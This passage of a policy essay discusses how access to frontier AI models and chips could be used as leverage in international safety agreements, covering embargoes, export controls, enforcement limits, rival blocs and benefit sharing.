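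As a rough illustration, in the bargaining example used earlier, a benefit worth 4 kept all five countries in a demanding agreement. If each country thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing the benefit even while complying, the benefit would have to be worth about 5.3 to keep them all in.

The damage may also outlast the restrictions. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares them to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, which came when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the Anthropic order "another wake-up call" for Europe. China published draft controls on exports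 of AI technology in October 2026, so a government that turned to a Chinese supplier might face similar uncertainty.

At the G7 summit that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. This could become a market-access incentive if the United States published the conditions for gaining and losing that access. Without such conditions, a government would be relying on US goodwill.

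Some emergencies will leave no time for notice or an appeal, so an agreement could treat dangerous models separately from countries that break the rules. If a model turned out to be unsafe, its home government would suspend it for both domestic and foreign users, since criminals at home can misuse it as easily as those abroad. Excluding a country would require a waiting period and evidence that it had broken a commitment. A member could then lose access to one model through no fault of its own, but it would keep access to the others.

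### What the United States and China could lose

The most serious objection to these schemes is that they put the least pressure on the United States and China, the countries that matter most. Both can build their own frontier models, so neither needs access to someone else's. They also sell each other relatively little frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their services out of China, so a mutual ban would change little there.

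Their companies do need foreign customers, however. Suppose an American developer earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, and the EU requires an extra month of testing before each release. If the company delayed only its European releases, it would lose at most a twelfth of its European revenue in a year with one major release, or less than 2% of its total revenue. Leaving Europe would cost it 20%, so it would do the testing. But if the EU told it to withhold its best model everywhere for a year, leaving might well be cheaper. Market access can therefore persuade companies to accept testing and transparency requirements much more easily than a pause.

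The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Europe and its partners have leverage too, since both American and Chinese developers depend on a chip industry that needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But using this leverage against the United States would be a desperate step for Taiwan, which relies on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally. Their position in the supply chain is more useful for helping the United States restrict others than for restraining it.

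### Downloads and remote access

Customs officers can stop a scanner at a port, but they cannot stop somebody from downloading a model at home. Users can also reach a foreign model through a server in a third country, and CEPA mentions reports that China obtained access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. The import rule is also hard to enforce for products that AI only helped to design, because inspecting a brake would not reveal that an engineer had used an uncertified model to improve it.

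Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to develop further. Their proposal to license large data centres would help, because running a big model for many customers takes a lot of chips. Governments could also make banks, hospitals and public agencies keep records of the models they use. These customers risk a lot by breaking the law, and they provide much of the revenue that a developer would lose if it were shut out of the market.

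Some illegal use would continue despite such measures, but a market condition can affect a company that wants to sell even if some people evade it. It has much less effect on a developer that gives its model away. The AI Act's duties for the largest models apply to open models too, but no regulator can recall the weights once they are on thousands of computers. Certification requirements would not deter a criminal who wants a model without safeguards. To prevent this kind of misuse, governments would have to influence the developer before it published the weights.

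In a more promising use of access, the United Arab Emirates proposed that Pax Silica build a platform to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The platform is apparently meant to reassure the United States that the chips will not be diverted. Still, a country that needs chips has offered to accept monitoring to get them, and a safety agreement could require the same information.

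### Easier terms from a rival

If one group of countries demands safety tests and another does not, a government can join the less demanding group. Neither Pax Silica nor, as far as Tanner and colleagues report, the Chinese organisation asks for tests, so governments do not face that choice today. An American proposal to add tests could drive members towards China. CEPA also argues that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5, would probably match its abilities within months, and are outside American export controls.

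Countries that control exports of weapons technology have dealt with a similar problem through a "no undercut" policy, under which members agree not to make a sale that another member has refused. Trager and colleagues suggest applying this policy to AI. It would work among Pax Silica members, but it would need China's agreement to cover most of the market. The United States and China could keep their organisations separate and still ask their partners for the same minimum, such as reporting serious incidents. A government could not then avoid that minimum by changing sides.

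A safer product may also be worth more to some buyers. A hospital might pay extra for a model that independent experts have tested, especially after an accident with a cheaper one. Such demand would help spread safeguards against problems customers care about, such as errors and data leaks, but customers would have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect people in other countries.

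### Exclusion and independent development

Governments that lose access, or fear losing it, may build their own AI. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected when an American rule of January 2025 put them in a second tier for chip exports. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Kerry reports that 46 countries are putting public money into some 135 projects for "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control. Most of these governments also had other motives, including jobs and national security, so the figures do not show how many projects exist because of American restrictions.

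Few of these countries could become independent soon. Kerry and colleagues found that no country, not even the United States or China, can build every part of the AI supply chain alone. Scher and colleagues think the chip industry would be hard to copy in secret, though they note that China already makes some notable AI chips.

Excluding a country becomes less effective over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect chip controls to work only for a limited time. Members of an agreement would have to use that time to bring in more countries.

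### Sharing the benefits

Governments could attract members by offering countries something they would not otherwise have. The Montreal Protocol did this with its fund, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues want their proposed organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology and spread its benefits. At the UN's Geneva dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues.

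Some benefits are easier to take back than others. A provider can switch off an online service in minutes. A data centre on the recipient's own territory is harder to take away, although it still needs spare parts and new chips. Training for regulators and a copy of a well-tested open model would be nearly impossible to withdraw. A country that distrusts the United States or China would value these last two benefits most, but once it had them, it could keep them while ignoring its safety commitments.

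Members could divide the package to allow for this, giving the training and the open model when a country joined, and computing power in yearly instalments as long as the country published its reports and admitted evaluators. A government could plan its hospitals and schools around the permanent part and would still have a reason to comply the following year.

Shared benefits would appeal most to countries that have little AI of their own, many of which have asked for this kind of help. The benefits would do little to persuade the United States or China, which would have to pay for most of them.
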